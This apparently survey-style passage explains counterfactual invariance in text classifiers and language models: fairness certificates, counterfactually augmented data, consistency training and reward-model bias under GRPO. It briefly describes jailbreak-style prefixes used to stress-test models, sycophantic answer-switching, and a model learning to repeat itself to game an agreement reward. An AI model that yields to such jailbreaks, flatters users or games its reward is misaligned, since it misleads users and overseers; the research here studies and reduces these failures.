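4. Compare this distance with 0.0003, the largest distance from "male" or "female" to any of its 50 nearest neighbors. Issue a certificate if the provable distance is at least as large.

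Chen and colleagues obtained certificates for 45 of 50 sentences (90%) with a transformer that had 8 blocks, the repeated units of the network, but for 6 (12%) with one that had 10. Both models had a test accuracy of 88%. They acknowledge that the deeper model may be unfair or just harder to verify, and that they cannot determine which with their method.

The 90% is measured on a sample of 50 sentences, and each certificate is a proof about only one of them. Chen and colleagues define the score for held-out sentences but report drawing the 50 at random from the training set, 25 for each income class, so the result may not carry over to new sentences. Even for training sentences with the same class balance, 45 successes out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%.

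Running every swap would probably have settled all 50 cases, including whether any of the 44 uncertified sentences for the deeper model are real violations. The sentences follow a template with one word for the person's sex and sometimes "Husband" or "Wife". Allowing 51 words in each of two places gives 2,601 versions of a sentence, or about 130,000 for the whole sample. The transformers are tiny, with word vectors of only eight numbers, so testing every version would take little computation. Chen and colleagues justify zonotopes by the enormous number of possible substitutions, which makes sense for long texts with many synonyms but not for this template.

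The zonotope proof also covers more changes than gender swaps require. It allows every word's vector to shift, including those of words for occupation and education, and two gendered words to change independently. The proof can fail for a sentence because of points between the word vectors that no actual sentence uses.

In another respect, the certificates cover too little. The distance between "husband" and "wife" is 0.0006, twice the threshold. A certificate that barely passes therefore covers changing "male" to "female" in a married man's record, but not also changing "Husband" to "Wife". Based on the distances Chen and colleagues list for the 8-block model, 39 of the 50 sentences would pass a threshold of 0.0006.

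Much of the invariance comes from the word vectors. After the first step, "male" and "female" differ by at most 0.0003 in any coordinate, while the coordinates span a range of about 3.4. The classifier therefore receives nearly the same input for either word, and the zonotope analysis proves that the later layers do not amplify the remaining difference. Without the first step, the method certified none of the sentences. Giving all the gendered words identical vectors would have guaranteed invariance without any verification.

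Versions trained without gender information were only 82% to 83% accurate, and Chen and colleagues conclude that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction. The certificates make this explanation doubtful. If no gender swap can change a prediction, the choice between "male" and "female" did not determine it, so most of the 8-block model's extra accuracy probably comes from something else.

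### What belongs on the list

Chen and colleagues took their list of gendered terms from the trained word vectors. The neighbors of "female" include "nun" and "bride", but also "deer", "lion" and "busch". Proving that a prediction stays the same for "sex is deer" is harmless, but this extra requirement makes the proof harder to obtain without making the classifier fairer.

Words with several meanings cause similar trouble in ordinary comments. A program that swaps "straight" and "gay" turns "go straight home" into "go gay home", and a different output on that phrase would be weak evidence of a fault. Pruksachatkun and colleagues mention "Christmas tree" and "Diwali lights" as expressions that are hard to replace word by word. Leaving such terms out keeps the swaps sensible, but the proof doesn't cover them.

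Texts can also reveal a group without naming it. A comment about praying at the mosque may contain no listed identity term, so there is nothing to swap and the classifier passes automatically, even if it treats "mosque" as a sign of toxicity. Garg and colleagues raise the same concern about blindness, which hides identity terms from the classifier, because the classifier can still use other words that tend to accompany them.

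A poorly chosen word list can make a certificate guarantee the bias it was meant to rule out. Chen and colleagues also certified a toxicity classifier, with a fairness score of 50%, using groups of supposedly equivalent toxic terms. Their list of toxic words includes "gay", and their training placed its vector near those of common insults. If the classifier labels a certified comment toxic, it is therefore guaranteed to do the same after an insult is replaced with "gay", even if the insult was the only thing that made the comment toxic.

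### Bounds from samples

Interval and zonotope methods require access to a model's weights and become too imprecise for large language models. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses sampling. Its system, LLMCert-B, places a random prefix, such as a mixture of instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training, before several prompts that differ only in the group they mention. A bias detector then compares the responses. Repeating this many times gives a confidence interval for the probability that the responses to such a set of prompts are unbiased. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such tests, and one of its examples compares requests about a male and a female engineer over 1,000 random prefixes. If the detector found no bias in any of the 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval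 would run from 99.6% to 100%. This result allows for exceptions and holds only for the chosen distribution of prompts and the chosen detector. There is also up to a 5% chance that the sampling procedure produces an interval that misses the true probability. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues argue that sampling offers the strongest attainable guarantees for deployed models. That is plausible for an immense range of prompts, but not for one fixed prompt with 50 listed terms. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, a tester can run all 50 versions and check every response, even without access to the weights.

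## Does counterfactually augmented training data make classifiers invariant?

Counterfactually augmented training data can make a classifier less sensitive to an irrelevant attribute, but it does not ensure invariance. The data contain edited copies of ordinary training examples, and the effect depends on which parts the editors changed. Early sentiment classifiers trained this way mostly did better on new kinds of text, but classifiers of sentence pairs often did not, and some came to rely more on misleading words such as "not".

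### Two kinds of edited example

An editor can augment the training example "tasty Mexican food", labeled positive, in two ways. The editor can change the irrelevant part and keep the label, which gives "tasty Indian food", or change the relevant part and reverse the label, which gives "bland Mexican food". Garg's augmentation, which swaps identity terms, is of the first kind.

A linear classifier with two features shows what each kind of edit does. Let

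score = w₁ × word + w₂ × cuisine,

where the word is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, the cuisine is +1 for Indian and −1 for Mexican, and the label is +1 or −1. Suppose the word agrees with the label in 90% of reviews and the cuisine in 68%, as in the 200 restaurant reviews, and the two are independent given the label. Training that minimizes the squared difference between score and label gives w₁ = 0.76 and w₂ = 0.14.

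Suppose we add a copy of every review with the cuisine switched and the label kept. Each cuisine then occurs equally often with each label, and the weights become 0.80 and 0. Adding copies with the word and the label switched gives the same weights, because each cuisine again occurs equally often with praise and complaint.

Label-keeping edits don't reduce the weight a classifier puts on an irrelevant feature that nobody thought to change, such as the neighborhood. Label-flipping edits remove the weight from every unchanged feature, so nobody has to list the irrelevant ones. But they also remove it from any *relevant* feature that the editors did not change.

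### The founding study

The early studies, from 2019 to 2023, used models that are now old. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowdworkers to edit texts so that their labels flipped. For film reviews, the workers had to reverse the verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. This produced edited versions of 2,440 reviews, of which 1,707 were for training and 488 for testing. An edited review of a horror film was still about a horror film, so the word "horror" appeared equally often with both labels.

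The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each classifier got right. The linear classifier used weighted word counts.

| Training reviews | Linear, original tests | Linear, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

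The last two rows use equal amounts of data, so the better results on edited reviews do not come from extra examples. These results show that the classifier reacts when the verdict changes, but they do not directly test invariance to genre, which would require changing the genre while keeping the verdict. The evidence on genre comes from the linear model, where "horror" and "romantic" stopped being strong predictors.

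BERT was also more accurate on other kinds of text when trained on the combined data than when trained on the same amount of original data. Its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

The proportion of edited examples matters. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 edited reviews to 19,000 originals, the linear classifier classified only 76.2% of the edited test reviews correctly. In the two-feature model, adding edits in that proportion would reduce the correlation between cuisine and label by only about a sixth.

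### A linear explanation

Why would a classifier use an irrelevant feature when a relevant one is available? Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, answer with a model in which a hidden confounder z influences a relevant feature x₁ and an irrelevant feature x₂, and only x₁ influences the label:

- x₁ = bz + noise
- x₂ = cz + noise
- y = ax₁ + noise

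If the classifier observes x₁ exactly, it gives x₂ no weight. If it observes x₁ with a measurement error of variance e, x₂ becomes useful as a second source of information about x₁. With a, b, c and all other variances equal to 1, the weights are

w₁ = 3/(3 + 2e) and w₂ = e/(3 + 2e).

At e = 0, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, and at e = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2. The measurement error stands for the imperfect internal representations that a network learns from limited data. Editing x₁ independently of z breaks the connection between x₁ and x₂, so x₂ gets zero weight even when x₁ is noisy.

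The paper also considers the case in which the label causes the text. The editor then takes the place of the structural causal model and writes the review that would have existed if the verdict had been the opposite.

The theory predicts that replacing the relevant passages with random words should reduce accuracy on new kinds of text, and that replacing other words should do less harm or even help. For a linear sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, replacing the passages that people had identified as relevant reduced accuracy on Yelp by about 29 percentage points, while replacing the other words raised it by 1.5 points. The researchers call their analysis speculative, and it makes the important simplifying assumption that there is only one relevant feature, which the editor always changes.

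### When edits cover only some of the relevant features

Crowdworkers had also edited sentence pairs from SNLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared RoBERTa trained on 1,700 original pairs and 6,600 edited ones with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edited data gave no advantage on MNLI, which has sentence pairs from other sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but so did adding ordinary examples. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

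Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain such results by the relevant features that editors leave unchanged. Suppose every restaurant review comments on the food, the service and the price. Each comment agrees with the overall verdict 80% of the time and the cuisine agrees 68% of the time, all independently given the verdict. Least-squares training then gives these weights:

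| Training data | Food | Service | Price | Cuisine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 89.6% |
| Plus copies with the food comment and label reversed | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Plus copies with all three comments and the label reversed | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 89.6% |

In the second row, every service comment appears once with each label, just as every cuisine does, so training gives weight to neither. The classifier becomes exactly invariant to cuisine but less accurate than before. It is still less accurate in a city where cuisine and verdict are unrelated, because the first classifier's labels always follow the majority of the three comments.

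Joshi and He prove a similar result for normally distributed features. Let m be the share of the relevant signal that the edits change, measured by squared distance between the labels' averages. With the total relevant and irrelevant signals equal to 1, their definitions give a squared error of 1/6 without edits and 1/2 − m/(1 + m) with them. Incomplete edits therefore increase the error when m is below 1/2. Their stated threshold is higher, at about 0.77, but both thresholds imply that editing a small part of the relevant signal can be worse than editing nothing.

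They also tested this on SNLI by sorting the human edits into types, such as inserting words or replacing single words. RoBERTa trained on 700 originals and 700 insertions got 79.3% of new insertion examples right. It got 67.8% on single-word replacements, compared with 75.2% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. Training on more types of edit, with the total number of examples held fixed, improved accuracy on MNLI.

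Editors can also strengthen a spurious correlation. Most SNLI examples with a negation in the second sentence were already contradictions, and the human edits increased that share. Training on the edited data gave 55.7% accuracy on MNLI examples that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for training on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem when they added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which does not change the correct label.

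### Contrast sets

Label-flipping edits are also useful for evaluation. A *contrast set* is a small group of examples close to one test example, usually with different correct labels. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew the tasks well write such sets for ten datasets. They propose measuring *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

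BERT got 93.8% of ordinary film reviews right and 84.2% of the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. People did about equally well on both, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. A grammatical parser did much worse, with a consistency of only 17.3% on pairs like "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks", and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". This suggests the parser usually made the same choice regardless of what followed "with".

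Unlike invariance tests, contrast sets can expose a classifier that fails to react to a relevant change. For example, a classifier that always predicts the same label has a consistency of zero on sets that contain both labels. As with other stress tests, a high score applies only to the texts tested, which Gardner and colleagues emphasize. They also withheld similarly constructed sets from training because a model could learn regularities in how the editors write.

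### Automatic edits before language models wrote them well

Human edits are expensive. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the human editors with a word list and a dictionary:

1. Train a linear sentiment classifier and take the words with large weights.
2. For each word, search for two sentences with opposite labels that are nearly identical once a strongly weighted word is removed from each. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" form such a pair.
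3. Keep the word if the similarity of the remaining text exceeds 0.95.
4. Replace every kept word in the training texts with an antonym and reverse the label.

On the film reviews, this method selected 32 words, and human annotators judged 27 of them to be real evidence of sentiment. The classifier's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.4% on human-edited reviews but fell from 81.6% to 74.2% on original reviews. With 282 words chosen by people, the accuracies were 85.7% and 77.3%, respectively.

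In Kindle book reviews, "free" had a weight of −1.41 because it was common in complaints. After training with the automatic edits, its weight was −0.92, so the edits reduced the classifier's reliance on "free" but did not remove it. One likely reason some reliance remained is that a review gets an edited copy only if it contains a word on the list.

More varied automatic edits could do better. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, allowed larger rewrites and report that these rewrites outperformed human edits in some settings. In *CREST* (2023), adding machine-written edits equal to 4% of a film-review dataset improved accuracy on all the other datasets tested, but accuracy on them began to fall when the amount reached 85%.

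### Which words should an editor change?

An automatic editor has to find the relevant words, but measuring each word's effect separately can miss some of them. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, found that the estimated causal effect of a word shrinks considerably when a sentence contains several causally relevant words. For example, deleting "tasty" from "tasty food, friendly staff, great value" leaves a positive review, so "tasty" seems to have no effect. A method that selects words by their effects might then discard "tasty" along with an irrelevant word like "Mexican".

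Cheng and colleagues instead use two probabilities, which Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, define for a classifier's internal features. Applied to words, they are:

- *Probability of necessity*: given that the word is present and the review is positive, how likely is it that the review would stop being positive without the word?
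- *Probability of sufficiency*: given that the word is absent and the review is not positive, how likely is it that adding the word would make the review positive?

Suppose a review is positive exactly when it contains at least one word of praise, and 80% of the reviews with "tasty" contain another word of praise. For "tasty", the probability of necessity is then 20% and the probability of sufficiency is 100%. Both would be zero for "cuisine". These probabilities are counterfactual, so Cheng and colleagues need a monotonicity assumption to estimate them from data. "Tasty" might violate this assumption, since adding the word to a sarcastic complaint can make the complaint harsher.

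### Do language-model edits help outside the training distribution?

Language models can now write fluent edits in large numbers, but many tests of classifiers trained on these edits use data close to the training data, in the closest case ordinary examples from the same source. *Macro* (2026) added edits from several generators to the training data for two multilingual classification tasks. Only its own generator improved accuracy on the original test sets for both tasks, while one of the others lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Poor edits can therefore reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the same distribution as the original training data.

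Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used edited examples for testing. In SNLI, all 1,784 sentence pairs with "nobody is" in the second sentence are labeled "contradiction". Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini to edit the first sentence of such pairs so that a different label became correct, without changing the second. Only edits that passed checks by both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were kept. In the resulting validation set, "nobody is" no longer predicted the label.

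After training on these edits, a small classifier's contrast consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when a fresh sample of ordinary examples was mixed into each pass through the data. This is good evidence that the classifier learned to use the first sentence in pairs of this kind. However, the test edits came from the same procedure as the training edits and targeted the same sort of phrases. Román Jaimes reports no test on sentence pairs from another source, and on such pairs the earlier human edits had shown no advantage over ordinary data.

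*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) comes closer to such a test by training classifiers on edits written by a language model and testing them on edits prepared by people. Accuracy on the human edits generally improved for topic classification in several languages. The classifiers had therefore learned more than patterns specific to the language model's edits, but the test edits were still ones that flip the label.

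The broadest evidence comes from reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* combined two kinds of examples. In the first, Gemini 2.0 Flash made an answer better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, which should change the preference. In the second, the researchers placed two answers under an unrelated question and labeled them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or style should not affect the score.

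A reward model based on Gemma 2 correctly ranked 87.8% of answer pairs on RewardBench, a benchmark separate from the training data, compared with 82.5% for a model trained with an earlier augmentation method. The researchers then applied 23 kinds of alteration that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The model outperformed the competing models on 21 of them, although it had not been trained on these alterations.

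The model did generalize, but it was far from invariant. Its ranking accuracy was still 19.8% lower on the altered benchmark than on the original, compared with a drop of 21.5% for the earlier method. Every version trained with tie-labeled pairs did better than the one trained on quality-changing edits alone. One reason is that an edit for clarity may also change the length, so length can still predict the preferred answer in the edited pairs.

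These results justify trying language-model edits, especially when a developer can mix both kinds and keep plenty of ordinary data, but they do not show that such edits reliably help on unfamiliar text. Evidence for large language models is also limited, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning them has received little attention.

### What a guarantee would require

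Counterfactual augmentation is a training heuristic because the loss rewards correct labels on particular examples, which is different from requiring equal outputs on all counterfactual pairs. For label-keeping edits, invariance would follow if all of these conditions held:

- Every edited text is the true counterfactual text, and the edits include every value of the attribute.
- The original label is still correct after each edit.
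- The examples cover every text the classifier might receive, in the right proportions, or the classifier's form forces what it learns to carry over to the rest.
- Training finds the predictor with the lowest possible loss.
- That predictor is itself invariant.

The last condition can fail even when the others hold. Suppose again that a classifier's only input is whether a review contains "best tacos in town", a phrase that appears in every favorable review of Mexican food and in no other review. Suppose also that half of all diners like their meal, and that perfect edits give each diner a review of both Mexican and Indian food. A quarter of the resulting texts contain the phrase, and all of those are positive. Of the texts without it, one third are positive. The best prediction is therefore a 100% chance of "positive" with the phrase and 33% without it. For a satisfied diner, changing the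 cuisine from Mexican to Indian lowers the prediction from 100% to 33%, which violates invariance. More data and better optimization would bring the classifier closer to these predictions, so they would not fix the violation.

Logit pairing targets the last condition, but only on the pairs used in training. Label-flipping edits don't require a list of irrelevant attributes, but they must change every relevant feature without introducing new correlations. The edits to SNLI left some relevant features unchanged and introduced new correlations.

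*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* bounds the error in the learned weights, but only under strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that all attributes are yes-or-no, that the true reward depends on a few combinations of relevant ones, and that each edit perfectly changes one relevant attribute without affecting any irrelevant one. The bound grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant attributes, but even under these assumptions, the weights on those attributes need not be exactly zero.

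## Can training make a language model's open-ended answers invariant?

Training can make a language model's open-ended answers depend less on irrelevant details of the prompt, but no method tried so far has made them invariant. One reason is that the reward models developers use to make answers more helpful can favor different answers for different groups of people.

### When are two answers the same?

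Suppose a man and a woman each ask a chatbot to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. Requiring identical answers would be too strict for a model that samples its replies. But if we required only similar wording, the two answers could match in almost every sentence while only the woman's adds that variable rates are risky for people who interrupt their careers.

Demir and colleagues therefore compare what the answers amount to. Let x and x' be two prompts that differ only in the attribute, and let Y be the model's answer. H(Y) stands for the answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The model is invariant on this pair if, for every possible value h,

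p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x').

The condition concerns how often the model gives each kind of answer. If 30% of the answers to each prompt recommend a financial adviser, the model does not violate the condition by recommending one to a particular man and not to a particular woman.

The definition doesn't specify how close the two sides of "≈" must be, and nobody can compute either side directly because H has no general formula. Demir and colleagues use a reward model's scores as a substitute during training and other language models as judges to test the result.

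### Learning from the answer to a clean prompt

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts, without using labeled correct responses. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* defines the general objective as the average distance between the model's outputs, or its internal states, on two versions of an input.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied the idea to multiple-choice questions that the model answers after writing out its reasoning:

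1. Ask the model a question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B. Choose the suggested option at random, so that the cue carries no information about the correct answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer in response to the question with the cue.

The tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, and new kinds of questions. Before training, a user's suggestion made the model choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often than without the suggestion. Training reduced this effect to 3 points. In a control model given similar training on questions without cues, the effect was still 16 points.

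The benefit partly carried over to eight other biases, whose average effect fell from 43 to 27 points. For example, the model changed a correct answer 17% of the time when the user asked "Are you sure?", down from 50%. But its sensitivity to the order of two answers barely changed, and its answers to paraphrased questions became no more consistent. A model can therefore learn to ignore one kind of cue without becoming insensitive to wording in general.

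Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this output-level method with one that matches the model's internal activations. Let h be the vector of numbers that a layer passes on at one token position. The activation-level loss is

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and matching positions. The vector h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. Irpan and colleagues used only positions in the ending that the two prompts share, because training on every position disrupted the model's behavior.

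An earlier experiment motivated this loss. When they copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the prompt with the cue, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. The table shows how often trained models avoided such suggestions, without any copying:

| Model | Before training | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
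| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on questions without a cue changed by at most 2.5 points. The two methods produce similar results in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output-level training moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while activation-level training hardly reduced the output-level loss.

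Later work has added other targets, such as attention patterns (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026). The choice of target may matter less than the training prompts. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models with four methods, always placing the cue before the answer options. The improvement was usually much smaller when the models were tested with the cue after the options. Correct suggestions also lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had not learned to tell when a suggestion is right.

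### What if the clean answer is bad, or there is no clean prompt?

Consistency training depends on the model already answering the clean prompt well. Otherwise, it trains the model to give the same bad answer more reliably. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they kept only prompts whose clean versions the model refused. In their sycophancy experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when they trained it on the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to clean prompts.

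Some attributes also have no clean version. Chua and colleagues point out that answer options must always be listed in some order. Similarly, a question about a male patient is not the clean version of a question about a female patient, and copying his answer word for word would give her the wrong pronouns.

Rewarding agreement alone carries another risk. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, answer an altered version, then undo the alteration and answer again. They propose rewarding the model when its first and last answers match, but warn that it may simply learn to repeat itself because both answers appear in the same text. They found that stopping training early was key to preventing this.

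### How reward models pass on a dependence

Developers usually want helpfulness as well as consistency, so they train the model by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a rater preferred one of the two. It typically assumes that

probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This is the Bradley-Terry model. If raters prefer different answers for different groups of users, the reward model can learn that pattern and pass it on.

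Demir and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series for such a dependence. They sampled answers to prompts that mentioned either a Black or a white person, or either a woman or a man. They kept only answers that contained none of the gender or race words on their swap list, and scored each answer under both versions of its prompt. Any difference in score must then come from the prompt:

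| Comparison | All answers | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White prompt minus Black prompt | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.15 |
| Male prompt minus female prompt | +0.24 | +0.38 | +0.09 |

They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using 16 answers per prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the better answers more likely. The average preference of 0.24 for white and male prompts doesn't affect training, because it raises all 16 scores equally.

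But answers also score better under the prompt the model wrote them for. This bonus is half the difference between the last two columns, or about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO does not remove the bonus, because it varies between answers to the same prompt. The model therefore gets more reward for tailoring its answers to each demographic group.

### Penalties on the reward model

One remedy is to make the reward model depend less on the attribute. Wang and colleagues took 35,567 preference examples that mention demographic terms, sorted them into 60 groups, and trained reward models on them using the independence penalties first developed for classifiers. They then used these reward models to train language models and measured the effects of gender, race and age on yes-or-no decisions. The average effect was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty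 and 0.058 with the marginal penalty.

The improvement was uneven. On questions that only hint at a person's group, the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. As with classifiers, even a perfectly enforced penalty would not guarantee invariance.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on group differences to the reward model's training. One of its three constraints, called "counterfactual fairness", applies among examples with the same value of a permitted attribute, such as age. It requires the reward model to give the answers that raters preferred the same average probability of winning in every group. Despite its name, the constraint doesn't compare counterfactuals.

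This constraint can hold even when invariance fails. Suppose raters preferred condescending answers when the user was a woman. A reward model that reproduced the raters' choices equally well for women and men would satisfy the constraint, but it would score the same condescending answer differently depending on the user's gender.

Choi and colleagues also bound how much fairness a language model can lose during reinforcement learning:

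group gap after training ≤ group gap before training + √(2D).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. With D = 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.2. With D = 0.5, the bound is 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, so it rules out nothing. Another theorem states that training with a fair reward model produces a language model at least as fair as training with an ordinary one, up to a small error.

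Their benchmark results are weak evidence for that theorem because they mostly used the reward model to pick among existing answers. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, they chose the option with the highest reward. For questions without enough information to answer, the bias score with Gemma 2 2B fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the constraint.

### Matched pairs of prompts

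Demir and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how the language model learns from it. Their dataset has 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. The prompts come from four public sources and include health questions, everyday requests and questions about public figures. Each pair has one of three labels:

| Label | Pairs | How the two answers should relate | Example |
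|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth, tone and assumed ability | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Different content where the attribute calls for it | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either the same or different | Advice before a blind date |

They started from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to people, to keep its initial bias low. They then used GRPO on the invariant pairs, either alone or with one of four additional objectives:

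- *Response Matching* penalizes differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same preceding text.
- *Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer under its own prompt and, with gender or race words swapped, under the other prompt. The answer's reward is the average of the two scores.
- *Reward Expectation Matching* penalizes the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts.
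- *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* also compares average rewards, but scores both sets of answers under the same prompt.

Reward Symmetrization does not directly penalize unequal treatment. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

Reward Expectation Matching does penalize it. Let μ and μ' be the average rewards for x and x'. The loss is ½(μ − μ')², and its gradient is

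(μ − μ')∇μ − (μ − μ')∇μ'.

If μ is larger, training lowers it and raises μ'. In practice, this means adjusting the reward of each answer to x by

−α × (μ − μ') × (the answer's reward − the average reward of the other answers to x).

If α is 0.1, μ exceeds μ' by 2, and an answer scores 3 points above the others, its training reward falls by 0.6. Rewards for answers to x' are adjusted in the opposite direction.

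### Why both answers need the same prompt

The trouble with comparing μ and μ' is that rewards under different prompts have no common scale. Write the reward as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula, c(x) cancels, because both answers respond to x. The preference data therefore do not determine c(x), but it affects the comparison between prompts:

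μ − μ' = (average of q for x) − (average of q for x') + c(x) − c(x').

Suppose the model gives equally good answers to a woman and a man, with an average q of 5, but c is 1 for the woman's prompt and 3 for the man's. The average rewards are then 6 and 8. Training to close this gap would push the rewards up for the woman's answers and down for the man's, so the answers would no longer be equally good.

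The transformed version uses an edit function τ, which swaps words such as "she" and "he" so that an answer fits the other prompt. Under the woman's prompt x, it compares her answers y with the man's rewritten answers τ(y'):

average of r(x, y) − average of r(x, τ(y')) = average of q(x, y) + c(x) − average of q(x, τ(y')) − c(x).

Now c(x) cancels. In the example, both sets of answers score 6 under the woman's prompt and 8 under the man's, so the gap between the sets is zero under each prompt. The loss is half the sum of the two squared gaps.

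The bonus for tailored answers does not cancel, and it shouldn't. If the woman's answers outscore the man's rewritten answers under her prompt, the gap is positive and training reduces it. Even if every gap is zero, the answers may not be invariant, because a blunt answer and a patronizing one can earn the same reward. The edit function also leaves names unchanged, so whatever they reveal about a person stays in the text.

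### What happened during training

Ordinary GRPO raised the reward model's helpfulness scores on prompts that mention no person, but it also increased demographic differences. After 1,000 steps, the model trained this way had the largest gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions in the Difference Awareness benchmark where equal treatment is correct.

All four objectives reduced these differences while reaching a similar reward, but none restored the starting model's invariance. With Reward Expectation Matching, for example, the DiscrimEval gap ended far above its starting value. Demir and colleagues describe the starting model as invariant but unhelpful, so it is not a practical alternative. A larger α made the transformed version's DiscrimEval gap smaller, but an α of 0.2 also lowered the reward and the judges' scores.

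Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests and much worse on free text. In one pair of prompts, a white user and a Black user both ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. Both answers discuss budgets and automatic transfers, but only the answer to the Black user recommends workshops at churches. The model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts were nearly the same (an average divergence of 0.005). A forced choice depends on very few tokens, so small differences rarely change it. In a long answer, however, the model can insert a short phrase about race while barely raising the average divergence, and everything it writes afterward follows from that phrase.

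Models trained with Reward Symmetrization still wrote whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary, probably because such text scores well under both prompts in a pair. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the best scores from the judges. For example, a user asked how to help a grandmother find a Medicare plan, describing her as white in one prompt and Black in the other. After ordinary GRPO, only the answer about the Black grandmother discussed "culturally competent" support and disparities in care, and the pair scored 47 out of 100. After Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, both answers gave practical advice and the pair scored 95.

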